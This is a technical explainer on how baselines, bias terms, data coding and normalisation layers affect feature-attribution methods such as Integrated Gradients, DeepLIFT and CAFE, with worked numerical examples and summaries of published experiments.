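The condition on the products contains no bias terms, so even in an ordinary network that has them, a baseline of zeros contributes nothing to any weighted sum in the first layer. Later layers receive non-zero reference activations, but these come from the bias terms and would be the same in a network with no inputs. The baseline's values therefore stay out of the computation even without the bias-free copy. The copy's purpose is to bring the neurons and the output to zero, which also depends on the activation function.

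The sigmoid doesn't return 0 at zero, and neither does softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that returns ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that a bias-free classifier has one hidden neuron, which feeds two class outputs with weights of 3 and −1. On an input of zeros, its output depends on the activation function as follows:

| Activation function of the hidden neuron | Value at zero | Outputs for the two classes | Probability of the first class |
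|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU or tanh | 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 88% |
| Softplus | 0.69 | 2.08 and −0.69 | 94% |

In the last two rows, the classifier confidently predicts the first class, although it has used no baseline value and has no bias terms. This isn't leakage, since no feature supplied the 0.5 or the 0.69. But the reference output is far from neutral, so the scores explain the change from a confident prediction. In a deeper network, the constants would also change where later neurons start on their activation curves, which can redistribute scores much as leakage does.

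Srinivas and Fleuret treat such constants as implicit biases. They approximate the activation function near the neuron's current sum with a straight line, and the implicit bias is the line's intercept on the vertical axis. It is always zero for ReLU, but 0.5 for a sigmoid at a sum of zero.

The result of removing a network's bias terms can depend on how the network is written. For example, y = 4 × sigmoid(x) has no explicit bias term and outputs 2 at x = 0. Because sigmoid(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2), the same function can be written as y = 2 tanh(x/2) + 2, where the final 2 is a bias term. With bias terms removed, the first version still outputs 2 at x = 0, while the second outputs 0.

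The condition f(0) = 0 also matters in practice for methods that rely on it. LRP uses the multiplier f(z)/z, which treats the neuron's output at a sum of zero as zero. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, this multiplier is about 0.5025/0.01 = 50, while DeepLIFT with a reference sum of zero first subtracts the sigmoid's output at zero, 0.5, and gets 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, because a few features received most of the attribution. They suspected that these very large multipliers caused the problem.

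Dejl and colleagues state that a zero baseline forces a zero or uniform output. This holds for the ReLU and GELU networks in their experiments, provided the reference model leaves out every added constant. It does not hold for networks that use sigmoid or softplus, which are nonzero at zero. They say that CAFE works with these functions too, and it avoids this problem by using the activation function's actual value on the baseline.

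### No experiment compares baselines

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE against nine other methods on seven tabular datasets and on synthetic data. In every comparison, the methods that accept a baseline used a vector of zeros. The results can rank the methods, but they don't show whether a baseline of means or medians would have masked more. The GELU neuron with the baseline (1, 1) is a worked example, not part of the experiments.

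The synthetic data would have been a poor test of the baseline in any case. Each label is a weighted sum of continuous features, each paired with a binary feature that can switch it off. The continuous features come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and each binary feature equals 1 in at most 30% of cases. The median of every feature is therefore zero, which makes a zero baseline and a median baseline identical on this data. The "ground-truth" score of a continuous feature is its weight times its value, which already measures the effect relative to zero, so a method with a different baseline would score worse for that reason alone.

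Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE, in its most conflict-sensitive setting and with a baseline of zeros, never understates a conflict within a single neuron of a ReLU network. They neither prove nor disprove this for other baselines. Their proofs of completeness and missingness work for any baseline.

Appendix B.3 supports the use of zeros by argument alone. The narrow claim that zeros keep the baseline's values out of the computation needs no experiment, because it follows from multiplying by zero. But experiments are needed to determine how much masking other baselines cause in trained networks.

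## What happens to the effect of the bias terms

A baseline of zeros keeps its own values out of the network, but the bias terms of an ordinary network still act during the reference run. Suppose the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has a bias term of −1:

f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

For the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and so is the output. With the baseline (0, 0), the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Integrated Gradients moves the sum steadily from −1 to 2, so the neuron is inactive and its gradient is zero for the first third of the path. The average gradient is two thirds of (2, −1), which gives scores of about 2.67 for x₁ and −0.67 for x₂. DeepLIFT's Rescale slope is (2 − 0)/(2 + 1) = ⅔, so its scores are the same.

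Without the bias term, the scores were 4 and −1 and the output was 3. The bias term lowers the output by 1, and both methods spread this reduction over the features. The score of x₁ falls by 1.33 and the score of x₂ rises by 0.33. Neither baseline value has leaked, since both are zero. But the ReLU's output depends only on the sum it receives, so a starting sum of −1 has the same kind of effect whether it comes from a bias term or from a feature's baseline value, as with the earlier baseline (0, 1).

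A bias term of +1 would not change the scores. The sum would run from 1 to 4, so the neuron would be active throughout and the scores would still be 4 and −1. Under completeness, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output. The bias term's contribution would be included in the baseline's output of 1, so the scores would add up to 3 although the output is 4.

If the reference run uses the bias-free reference model instead, the sum starts at 0 and the slope is 1. The scores are then 4 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and −1 for the bias term, which add up to the full output of 2.

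### How CAFE keeps the bias terms separate

CAFE, Dejl and colleagues' method, computes these scores by keeping two non-negative totals for each neuron, one for whatever raises its value and one for whatever lowers it.

At the input layer, the totals are the distances of each feature from its baseline value:

s⁺ = max(x − x′, 0) and s⁻ = max(x′ − x, 0)

With the input (2, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the upward totals are 2 and 1, and the downward totals are 0.

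At a weighted sum, CAFE multiplies the totals by the weights, and a negative weight turns an upward push into a downward one. CAFE adds a positive bias term to the upward total and a negative one to the downward total. In the example, the upward total is 2 × 2 = 4, and the downward total is 1 from x₂ plus 1 from the bias term.

CAFE needs the bias-free copy because the upward total minus the downward total, 4 − 2 = 2, has to equal the difference between the neuron's sums in the two runs. With the bias-free copy, the sums are 2 and 0, so the difference is 2. In an ordinary reference run, the starting sum would be −1 and the difference would be 3, because the bias term would cancel between the runs and its effect would not be scored.

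At an activation function, CAFE has to estimate how much of each total passes through, and it uses two estimates:

- The linear flow follows the straight line between the two points on the activation curve, as the Rescale rule does. It counts only effects that are visible in the neuron's output.
- The peak flow also counts effects that opposing inputs have cancelled. To find them, CAFE checks what the activation function would return if only the upward or only the downward total were present.

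CAFE combines the flows as (1 − c) × linear flow + c × peak flow, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. It also caps the linear flow at the size of the peak flow, which kept its scores small for the GELU neuron.

For the input (2, 1), the neuron is active and the scores are 4, −1 and −1 for every c. The constant c matters when the ReLU is inactive. For the input (1, 3), the weighted sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the output is 0. At c = 0, every score is zero. At c = 1, CAFE gives x₁ a score of 2 because its positive contribution would have produced an output of 2 by itself. It then divides −2 between x₂ and the bias term in proportion to their contributions of −3 and −1, which gives them scores of −1.5 and −0.5. At c = 0.5, which Dejl and colleagues suggest for users with no particular preference, all three scores are half their values at c = 1.

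A backward pass then traces the output neuron's totals back to their origins. Each feature receives a positive and a negative score, and all the bias terms in the network together receive one of each. The scores satisfy a modified form of completeness:

sum of feature scores + bias score = F(x) − F₀(x′)

where the negative scores count as negative and F₀ is the bias-free copy. With a baseline of zeros and an activation function that returns 0 at 0, F₀(x′) is zero, and the scores add up to the output itself. Ordinary completeness subtracts F(x′), the explained network's own output on the baseline, so two methods can both be complete and still divide up different amounts.

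### The XNOR network

Dejl and colleagues illustrate the bias score with the small network mentioned earlier that outputs 1 if its two binary inputs agree and 0 if they differ, a function called XNOR. Such a network can have two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

On the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons output 0, so the network's output of 1 comes entirely from the last neuron's bias term. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT again give both inputs a score of zero. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which can detect some cancelled effects, also returns zeros because the two inputs cancel symmetrically.

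CAFE with c = 1 gives each input a positive and a negative score of 1, and the bias terms a positive score of 1. The input x₁ pushes h₁ up, which would lower y, and pushes h₂ down, which would raise y. The input x₂ does the reverse.

This result comes from two separate parts of CAFE, the bias-free reference run and the peak flows. The reference run lowers the reference output from 1 to 0, which leaves an output of 1 to explain, and CAFE attributes it to the bias terms whatever the value of c. The peak flows reveal the conflict, but at c = 0 both inputs would still score zero. They would also appear to score zero at c = 1 if the user asked for a single number per feature, because that number is the positive score minus the negative one.

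### What the faithfulness tests show

The main test on real data used baselines of zeros throughout and measured infidelity, the error in using a set of scores to predict how the output changes when the input changes. CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed on all seven datasets for ordinary feed-forward networks, and on five of the seven for transformers. The gains were often small. One of the larger ones was on HELOC, a set of home-equity credit applications, where CAFE's infidelity for smaller input changes was 11.89, compared with 13.81 for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

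In a ReLU network with a baseline of zeros, CAFE at c = 0 differs from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule only in using the bias-free copy, so comparing them shows the effect of removing the bias terms. On the feed-forward networks, CAFE at c = 0 did slightly worse than DeepLIFT on five datasets, equally well on one and slightly better on one. Its infidelity was 12.85 against DeepLIFT's 12.01 on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and 616.77 against 616.11 on Covertype, a forest-type dataset.

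By this measure, the bias-free reference run did not make the feature scores more faithful, and CAFE's advantage on these networks seems to come from its treatment of cancelled effects. The measure does not assess the bias score, since the test changes only the features. On the transformers, CAFE at c = 0 did better than DeepLIFT on all seven datasets, but CAFE also treats the attention patterns as constants there, so the bias-free reference run may not be the reason.

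### A comparison with a network nobody deployed

One could object that the reference activations come from a bias-free copy of the network that nobody trained or deployed, and that the explained network may never behave like this copy. In the neuron with the bias term of −1, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 increases the output by 3 if x₂ is 0 and by 2 if x₂ is 1. But x₁ receives a score of 4, which is the increase when x₂ is at its baseline value of 0 and the bias term is switched off.

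The bias terms receive their own scores, so the −1 is reported alongside the 4. We can think of a bias term as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. On this view, the bias-free copy is the original network with all its inputs set to zero, including this constant one.

This reply works for the total, but a single feature's score can still be wrong. Take the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x a score of 1. With the bias-free copy as the reference, the hidden neuron's sum goes from 0 to −1, and the ReLU outputs 0 at both ends. At c = 0, CAFE therefore gives x a score of 0 and the bias terms a score of 1. The bias-free reference thus reintroduces the failure that led Sundararajan and colleagues to reject the plain gradient.

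A higher c corrects some of the distortion. At c = 1, x regains its score of 1, and the bias terms get a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1. At c = 0.5, x gets ½. But a high c can also produce scores for effects that don't exist. Dejl and colleagues give the example of ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), whose output is zero for every x. At x = 1 and c = 1, CAFE gives x a score of +1 and the bias terms −1, because its activation rule considers one neuron at a time and doesn't account for the fact that the last ReLU never receives a positive input.

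An ordinary reference run on zeros compares two states of the deployed network, but the bias terms can alter the feature scores without their effect being shown separately. A bias-free reference run gives the bias terms their own score, but it starts from a state that the deployed network may never reach. The size of that score also depends on how the features are coded, since recoding a feature can turn part of its effect into bias.

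### Sharing out the bias terms or listing them

*Bias Also Matters* (Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, 2019) deals with bias terms without using a reference run. Near any given input, a network with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, behaves like a linear model g(x) = wx + b. The gradient supplies w, but attribution methods usually ignore b, even though it contributes to the correctness of the predictions. The paper's algorithm, Bias Back-propagation, starts at the output layer and passes each layer's bias back to the nodes that feed it, until all of b is attributed to the input features.

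For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the input (2, 1), the gradient part is 4 and −1, and the remaining −1, from the bias term, has to be split between the two features. An even split would give scores of 3.5 and −1.5, and a split proportional to the sizes of the two contributions would give 3.2 and −1.2. Integrated Gradients in effect splits it to give 2.67 and −0.67. Each pair adds up to 2, and nothing in the neuron gives an obvious reason to prefer one, because the bias term would be there whatever the features were. This is a good argument for giving the bias term a separate score, as CAFE does.

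Srinivas and Fleuret also keep the bias terms separate. They prove that the output of a ReLU network is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

where the second sum runs over every bias term in the network, including constants such as the averages in batch normalisation. They call the two sets of gradient terms together the full-gradient representation. For the example neuron it gives 4, −1 and −1. In any ReLU network the features' parts, xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ, are the scores that CAFE gives at c = 0 with a baseline of zeros. The difference is that CAFE adds up the bias terms' contributions, while the full-gradient representation lists them neuron by neuron.

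A referee pointed out in a report on the paper, published by NeurIPS (2019), that earlier work had already treated bias terms as inputs and found that Gradient × Input is then complete for ReLU networks.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no set of feature scores can, in general, both account for the output and depend only on the linear model that applies around the input. The reason is that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, which D scores cannot fully represent. They illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking of the two features reverses, although the same formula applies at both points.

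Someone who wants to explain the whole change from zero may not mind this, since x₂ mattered more at the start of the path. But anyone who wants to know how the model treats inputs like the current one would find it misleading. The full-gradient representation avoids the problem and needs no baseline. However, for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives x a score of zero and credits a bias term instead, as CAFE does at c = 0.

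A list of scores for thousands of neurons is also hard to read. For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret therefore turn the bias contributions of each convolutional filter into a map of the image and add up the maps, a method they call FullGrad. Because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales them, the values in the finished map no longer sum to the network's output.

### Training networks without bias terms

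The objection about the undeployed copy does not apply if the deployed network itself has no bias terms. Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers, with and without bias terms, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. They also measured how much Gradient × Input differed from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. The two methods should agree exactly in such networks when there are no bias terms.

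| Network | Accuracy with bias terms | Accuracy without | Difference between methods with bias terms | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The differences between the methods almost vanished, and those that remained came from approximating the integral.

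In the ordinary networks, the two methods disagree only because of the bias terms, so differences of 79% to 98% mean that bias terms strongly influence zero-baseline scores in trained networks. Gradient × Input gives a ReLU network the same feature scores as a bias-free reference run on zeros, so the figures also indicate how much the scores change when someone replaces the ordinary reference run with a bias-free one. The change from 2.67 to 4 in the two-feature neuron is not extreme by comparison.

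Hesse and colleagues found that removing the bias terms also did little harm outside images. They trained a small network on survey data with 118 medical attributes to predict whether a person would still be alive ten years later, and it performed almost the same without bias terms. They suspect that networks learn some way of compensating for the missing terms. Their bias-free AlexNet even had an advantage over the ordinary one when they reduced the contrast of the images, because its accuracy stayed the same while the ordinary AlexNet's fell sharply.

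They don't claim that this will work everywhere. A network without bias terms must output zero when its input is zero, which is a problem if zero is an ordinary input with a non-zero correct answer, so they advise checking each model before removing its bias terms. They also warn that the implied baseline of zeros tends to give low scores to features with values close to zero. These scores can be misleading, and removing the bias terms doesn't correct them.

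### B-cos networks

B-cos networks go further and replace the weighted sum itself. Each unit computes

|cos(x, ŵ)|ᴮ⁻¹ × (ŵ · x)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a constant that the designer sets. There is no bias term. If B is greater than 1, the unit responds strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, and this makes it nonlinear without a separate activation function.

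For any input x, a stack of such units reduces to one weight matrix W(x), and the output is W(x) multiplied by x. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the design to image generation, notes that this summary is complete because the network has neither explicit nor implicit bias terms. A feature's score is its value times its weight in W(x), so the method needs no reference run. An input of zeros gives an output of zero.

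Recent work has extended the design to other kinds of model. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models, which takes far fewer resources than training a B-cos model from scratch and gives equally faithful explanations. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies the design to graph neural networks, and describes earlier B-cos networks as competitive in both vision and language. Bias-free networks therefore have practical use, but only for people who are free to choose or convert the model they explain.

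Even without bias terms, two methods can divide the same output differently among the features. For example, a single B-cos unit with B = 2, ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and the input (4, 3) has a weighted sum of 4.8 and a cosine of 0.96, so its output is about 4.61. The unit's own explanation gives each feature 0.96 × 2.4, or about 2.30. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives about 1.66 and 2.95. Both pairs add up to the output, and neither is distorted by a bias term or baseline value. They differ because each feature also changes the cosine, and Integrated Gradients accounts for that change while the unit's own explanation treats the cosine as fixed.

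*SIC* (2025), a paper on image classification by similarity, defends treating W(x) as fixed. It argues that B-cos explanations satisfy the six axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, because W(x) is effectively constant when explaining a particular input. This is arithmetically correct, but W(x) depends on the same features whose influence the scores are supposed to measure.

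## Why zero means different things under different data coding

A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit and about 293 kelvin. A network could learn to make the same predictions from any of these scales, but an input of zero would mean the freezing point of water in Celsius, a very cold day in Fahrenheit and absolute zero in kelvin. Where a scale puts its zero is part of the data's coding and is often chosen for convenience, so the case for a baseline of zeros depends on that choice.

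### Recoding the two-feature neuron

For the neuron f = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and the input (2, 1), a baseline of zeros gave scores of 4 and −1. Suppose that someone subtracts 1 from each feature before it enters the neuron, so that the new features are u = x − (1, 1). Replacing x₁ with u₁ + 1 and x₂ with u₂ + 1 gives

f = ReLU(2u₁ − u₂ + 1)

The input is now (1, 0), and the output is still 3. With a baseline of zeros, the weighted sum rises from 1 to 3 and the slope is 1, so the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and −1 × 0 = 0. They add up to 2 rather than 3 because the neuron outputs 1 on the baseline. With the bias-free reference model, the feature scores are the same and the missing 1 becomes the bias term's score.

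The baseline (1, 1) gave these same scores in the old coding, since u = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1) are the same input. In the old coding, the baseline adds 2 and −1 to the weighted sum, which counts as leakage. In the new coding, all the baseline values are zero, so nothing leaks, but the same 2 − 1 = 1 is now in the bias term. The negative effect of x₂ is missing from the scores in both codings.

The same thing happens with any shift. Subtracting mᵢ from each feature i changes the bias term of a first-layer neuron from bⱼ to bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢmᵢ, and the input m becomes the zero vector. Any baseline can therefore be "zero" in some coding. Zeros add nothing to the weighted sums in the coding the network uses, as Dejl and colleagues argue, but that is no reason to put the origin at one input rather than another.

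When the inputs to an ordinary network are recoded with a different zero, the network can keep the same weights and the same activations in every neuron. The only difference is how each first-layer sum is divided between the features and the bias term. The coding a network was trained on therefore doesn't make its zero any less arbitrary. There is a better case for treating the original zero as special in a network without bias terms, because its output grows in proportion to the input only when measured from that zero, but even there someone chose the zero before training began.

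### Two networks that differ only in their zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested such a shift on the MNIST digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. They kept the same weights but added the sum of each first-layer neuron's weights to its bias to offset the subtraction. Both networks have the same outputs and gradients for every image, and both have an accuracy of 98.3%.

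Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same explanation, a requirement they call input invariance. Plain gradients met this requirement, as did Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods that look for the input patterns that excite a network's neurons. For methods that divide the output among the pixels, the results depended on the baseline. Deep Taylor Decomposition, for example, passes the output backwards through the layers and compares each neuron's input with a "root point". With a root point of zeros, it is equivalent to LRP. In a second shift, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of adding the same number to every pixel.

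| Method | Baseline | Scores after subtracting 1 from every pixel | Scores after adding a checkered pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | zeros, implied | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients | zeros | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients | lowest pixel value in the data | unchanged | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition (LRP) | zeros | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged |

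SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose scores it averaged.

A baseline of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. With the white baseline, a fully white pixel inside a stroke matches the baseline, so it scores zero under the missingness property, while the black background can receive scores. A baseline filled with each network's lowest pixel value is black for both.

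PatternAttribution estimates its root points from the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output, and adding a constant to the inputs does not affect a covariance. The checkered shift defeats the lowest-value baseline because that baseline has the same value everywhere, whereas a black image in the new coding has a checkered pattern. (This shift requires a fully connected first layer. A convolutional filter uses one bias term at every position, so it cannot compensate for a pattern that varies across the image.)

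In a third experiment, Kindermans and colleagues chose the shift to produce a particular explanation. For Gradient × Input, they added

m = ŝ / gradient − x

to each pixel, where ŝ is the score they wanted. If a pixel has a value of 0.25 and a gradient of 2, for example, and the desired score is 1, they add 0.25, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. They drew a cat as the desired pattern and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Every attribution method except PatternAttribution then showed a cat in its explanation of the digit. Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but someone who controls the coding could use it to mislead an auditor without changing a single prediction.

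### Moving the baseline with the data

A direct answer to this criticism is to recode the baseline along with the input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists Affine Scale Invariance as a desirable property of attribution methods. If a model switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and the input and baseline switch with it, the scores should stay the same. Formally, if a feature changes from x to cx + d and the model changes so that its predictions stay the same, the scores relative to the baseline value cx′ + d must equal the old scores relative to x′.

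Integrated Gradients has this property because the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ grows by a factor of c while the gradient shrinks by the same factor. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved it for a family of path methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) interprets the property as a condition on the path, which must keep its shape and only stretch to fit new endpoints.

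In the recoded neuron, the old baseline (0, 0) becomes (−1, −1). The weighted sum then runs from 0 to 3 again, and the scores return to 4 and −1. In the checkered experiment, the black image would have to include the checkered pattern. The two groups of researchers disagree about what a baseline is. Kindermans and colleagues test baselines as rules, such as "fill the image with zeros", and some of these rules produce a different image after a shift. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the baseline as one particular input, which keeps its meaning when the coding changes. On their view, Integrated Gradients passes the test with any baseline, but the instruction "use zeros" is incomplete unless the user says what the zeros stand for.

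*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeated the experiment but shifted the zero baseline along with the images. This restored the original explanation for a uniform shift of 0.5 but not for a cross-shaped one, and Tan concludes that no baseline can preserve the explanation under an uneven shift. That conflicts with the 2011 proof, which applies to one feature at a time and so allows a different shift for each pixel. If the bias terms compensate exactly and the baseline shifts by the same pattern as the input, the scores cannot change, so the failure must come from some detail of the set-up. Tan explains the failure with curves of the network's uncertainty, but these seem to cover only images with a single grey value, and the path from a cross-shaped baseline doesn't pass through such images.

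Moving the baseline also stops working if the reference run uses a bias-free copy. For the recoded neuron and the baseline (−1, −1), the copy's weighted sum is −2 + 1 = −1 instead of 0. The Rescale slope from −1 to 3 is ¾, so the scores are 3 for the first feature, −0.75 for the second and 0.75 for the bias term. In the old coding they were 4, −1 and 0. The bias terms contain the constants that compensate for the shift, so when the reference run omits them, the scores depend on the coding whatever the baseline is.

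### Zeros and means in standardised data

Practitioners often standardise each column of tabular data before training a network, by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An input of zeros then represents the mean of every column. Dejl and colleagues discuss zeros and means as competing baselines, but they are the same input when the data is standardised, so choosing between them amounts to choosing how to code the data.

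Suppose the people in a dataset have a mean age of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and a linear model gives standardised age a weight of 0.5. A 60-year-old has a standardised age of 2, so age gets a score of 1 against a baseline of zero. If the same model takes age in years instead, its weight is 0.05 and its bias term is lower by 2. Age then gets a score of 3 against a baseline of zero, because zero now represents a newborn rather than a person of average age. The difference comes only from subtracting the mean, since dividing by the standard deviation leaves zero where it was.

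| Coding of a numerical column | What a zero stands for |
|---|---|
| Original units | zero years, zero dollars and so on |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | the lowest value in the training data |
| Rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | the midpoint between the lowest and highest values |
| Standardised | the mean |

Whether a zero baseline is realistic also depends on how the data are coded. In standardised data, zero is the mean of each column, but an input made up of these means may still be impossible, such as a patient who has 30% of a diagnosis.

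Kindermans and colleagues point out that many of the methods would have passed their test if a normalisation step had undone the shift. Subtracting the mean does this, because adding a constant to every image raises the mean by the same amount. They don't consider normalisation a general solution, since other transformations would still cause problems. Subtracting the mean also makes the mean the baseline, without giving any reason to think that the mean represents absence.

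### Pixels, categories and DNA

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an image that looks black, but whether black is coded as zero depends on how the data are prepared. A common preprocessing step for ImageNet networks subtracts 0.485 from the red channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides by 0.229. Black then has a red value of about −2.12, and an image of zeros is close to mid-grey. In Tan's MNIST networks, pixel values run from −0.42 to 2.82, so zero is a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. Tan found that the classes were most evenly balanced near zero for some networks but far from it for others, including a copy with shifted inputs.

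The coding also affects which pixels can receive a nonzero score. *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responds to a criticism of Integrated Gradients by Adebayo and colleagues, who had reported that explanations hardly changed when they randomised a network's weights. It notes that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Against a black baseline, all of these pixels score zero for any network, and these shared zeros make two sets of scores look similar. The paper does not deal with shifted inputs.

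When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the other pixels and ignored the signs of the scores, the rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks fell to about 0.4, roughly what unrelated networks would produce, because both sets of scores still contain the same pixel values as a factor. When they kept the signs and included all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. With a baseline of zeros in the −1 to 0 coding, by contrast, all the black pixels would differ from the baseline and could receive scores.

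For categories, the usual coding is one-hot, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. Suppose that a linear model predicts an item's price from its colour:

price = 3 × red + 1 × green + 2 × blue

For a blue item, a baseline of zeros gives blue a score of 2. Statisticians often drop one column, because an item that is neither green nor blue must be red. The same model is then

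price = 3 − 2 × green − 1 × blue

and blue gets a score of −1. Both versions predict a price of 2. In the first, an input of zeros is an item with no colour, which never occurs in the data. In the second, it is a red item, and blue is indeed cheaper than red. The coding has reversed the sign of the explanation although the model treats every real item exactly as before.

DNA coding has the same redundancy. Each position in a sequence has four columns, for the letters A, C, G and T, and zeros in all four mean that the position has no letter. Suppose a neuron gives the four columns weights of 4, 1, 1 and 2. Adding 10 to all four weights and subtracting 10 from the bias term doesn't change the neuron's output for any real sequence, because exactly one of the four columns is 1. But it raises the contribution of an A, measured from a baseline of zeros, from 4 to 14.

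The background frequencies that Shrikumar and colleagues used as a baseline avoid this problem. If all four letters are equally common, the baseline contributes the average weight, which is 2 before the change and 12 after it. The total for the position therefore stays at 2 (4 − 2 before the change and 14 − 12 after it).

### Baselines for words

In a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own embedding, and training determines where the origin of the embedding space lies. If the next layer is a weighted sum with a bias term, adding the same vector to every embedding and adjusting the bias to compensate would leave the output unchanged.

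Researchers have used several stand-ins for a missing word, including padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used the embedding of padding to represent an empty question. This input was not neutral for their network, which answers questions about pictures. The network kept about 44% of its original accuracy because it still received the picture. They left out questions whose answer did not change when the text was emptied, since the scores would not have been informative.

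*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the padding embedding, the mean of all the embeddings, and the embedding of the mask token, which marks a hidden word during training. Shifting the whole embedding space would shift every baseline except the zeros. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) replaces missing words with other words, which also makes the position of the origin irrelevant. Sampling the replacements from a model trained on the same kind of text gave significantly better results than sampling from a general model.

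*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the mask token as the baseline in models that have one. The paper's model learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so it has been trained to treat a mask as missing information. Autoregressive models, including most chatbots, predict the next token and have no mask token. The paper argues that these models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information either.

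Zero baselines are still used. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses zero embeddings as the baseline to find which tokens lead two autoregressive Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use.

### Zero embeddings and normalisation layers

Current language models are transformers, which rescale each token's vector before most of their calculations. Many use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its typical size:

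RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here gᵢ is a learned weight, and ε is a small constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. An input of zeros gives an output of zeros. The LLaMA models also have no bias terms, so if every embedding is zero, every layer outputs zero and all possible next tokens are equally probable. The zero baseline therefore meets all of Dejl and colleagues' requirements here.

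LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the vector's components and finally adds a learned constant to each. An input of zeros, or any vector whose components are all equal, therefore produces those constants, which a bias-free copy would have to remove. Some older models also add a vector for each token's position before the first normalisation. If only the word embeddings are zero, the layer then receives the position vectors.

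The difficulty with zeros lies just beyond the baseline. On the straight path of Integrated Gradients, the embedding is αx, with α rising from 0 to 1. Normalisation removes most of the effect of α, except very close to zero, where ε dominates. The table gives the size of the normalised vector as a percentage of its limit when ε is 0.00001, for embeddings with a typical component size of 1 and of 0.02:

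| Position on the path (α) | Component size 1 | Component size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% |

With the larger embeddings, nearly all the change happens in the first 1% of the path. Small embeddings make the first layer's response more gradual, but later normalisation layers can amplify weak signals again.

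An abrupt change like this is hard to capture with evenly spaced points. For a model whose output is proportional to the normalised vector, with a component size of 1, a sum over 50 points that starts at α = 0.02 recovers only about 3% of the output change. If the 50 points start at α = 0, the sum is more than six times too large because the gradient there is enormous. In both cases the scores fail completeness by a wide margin, so the error is at least easy to detect.

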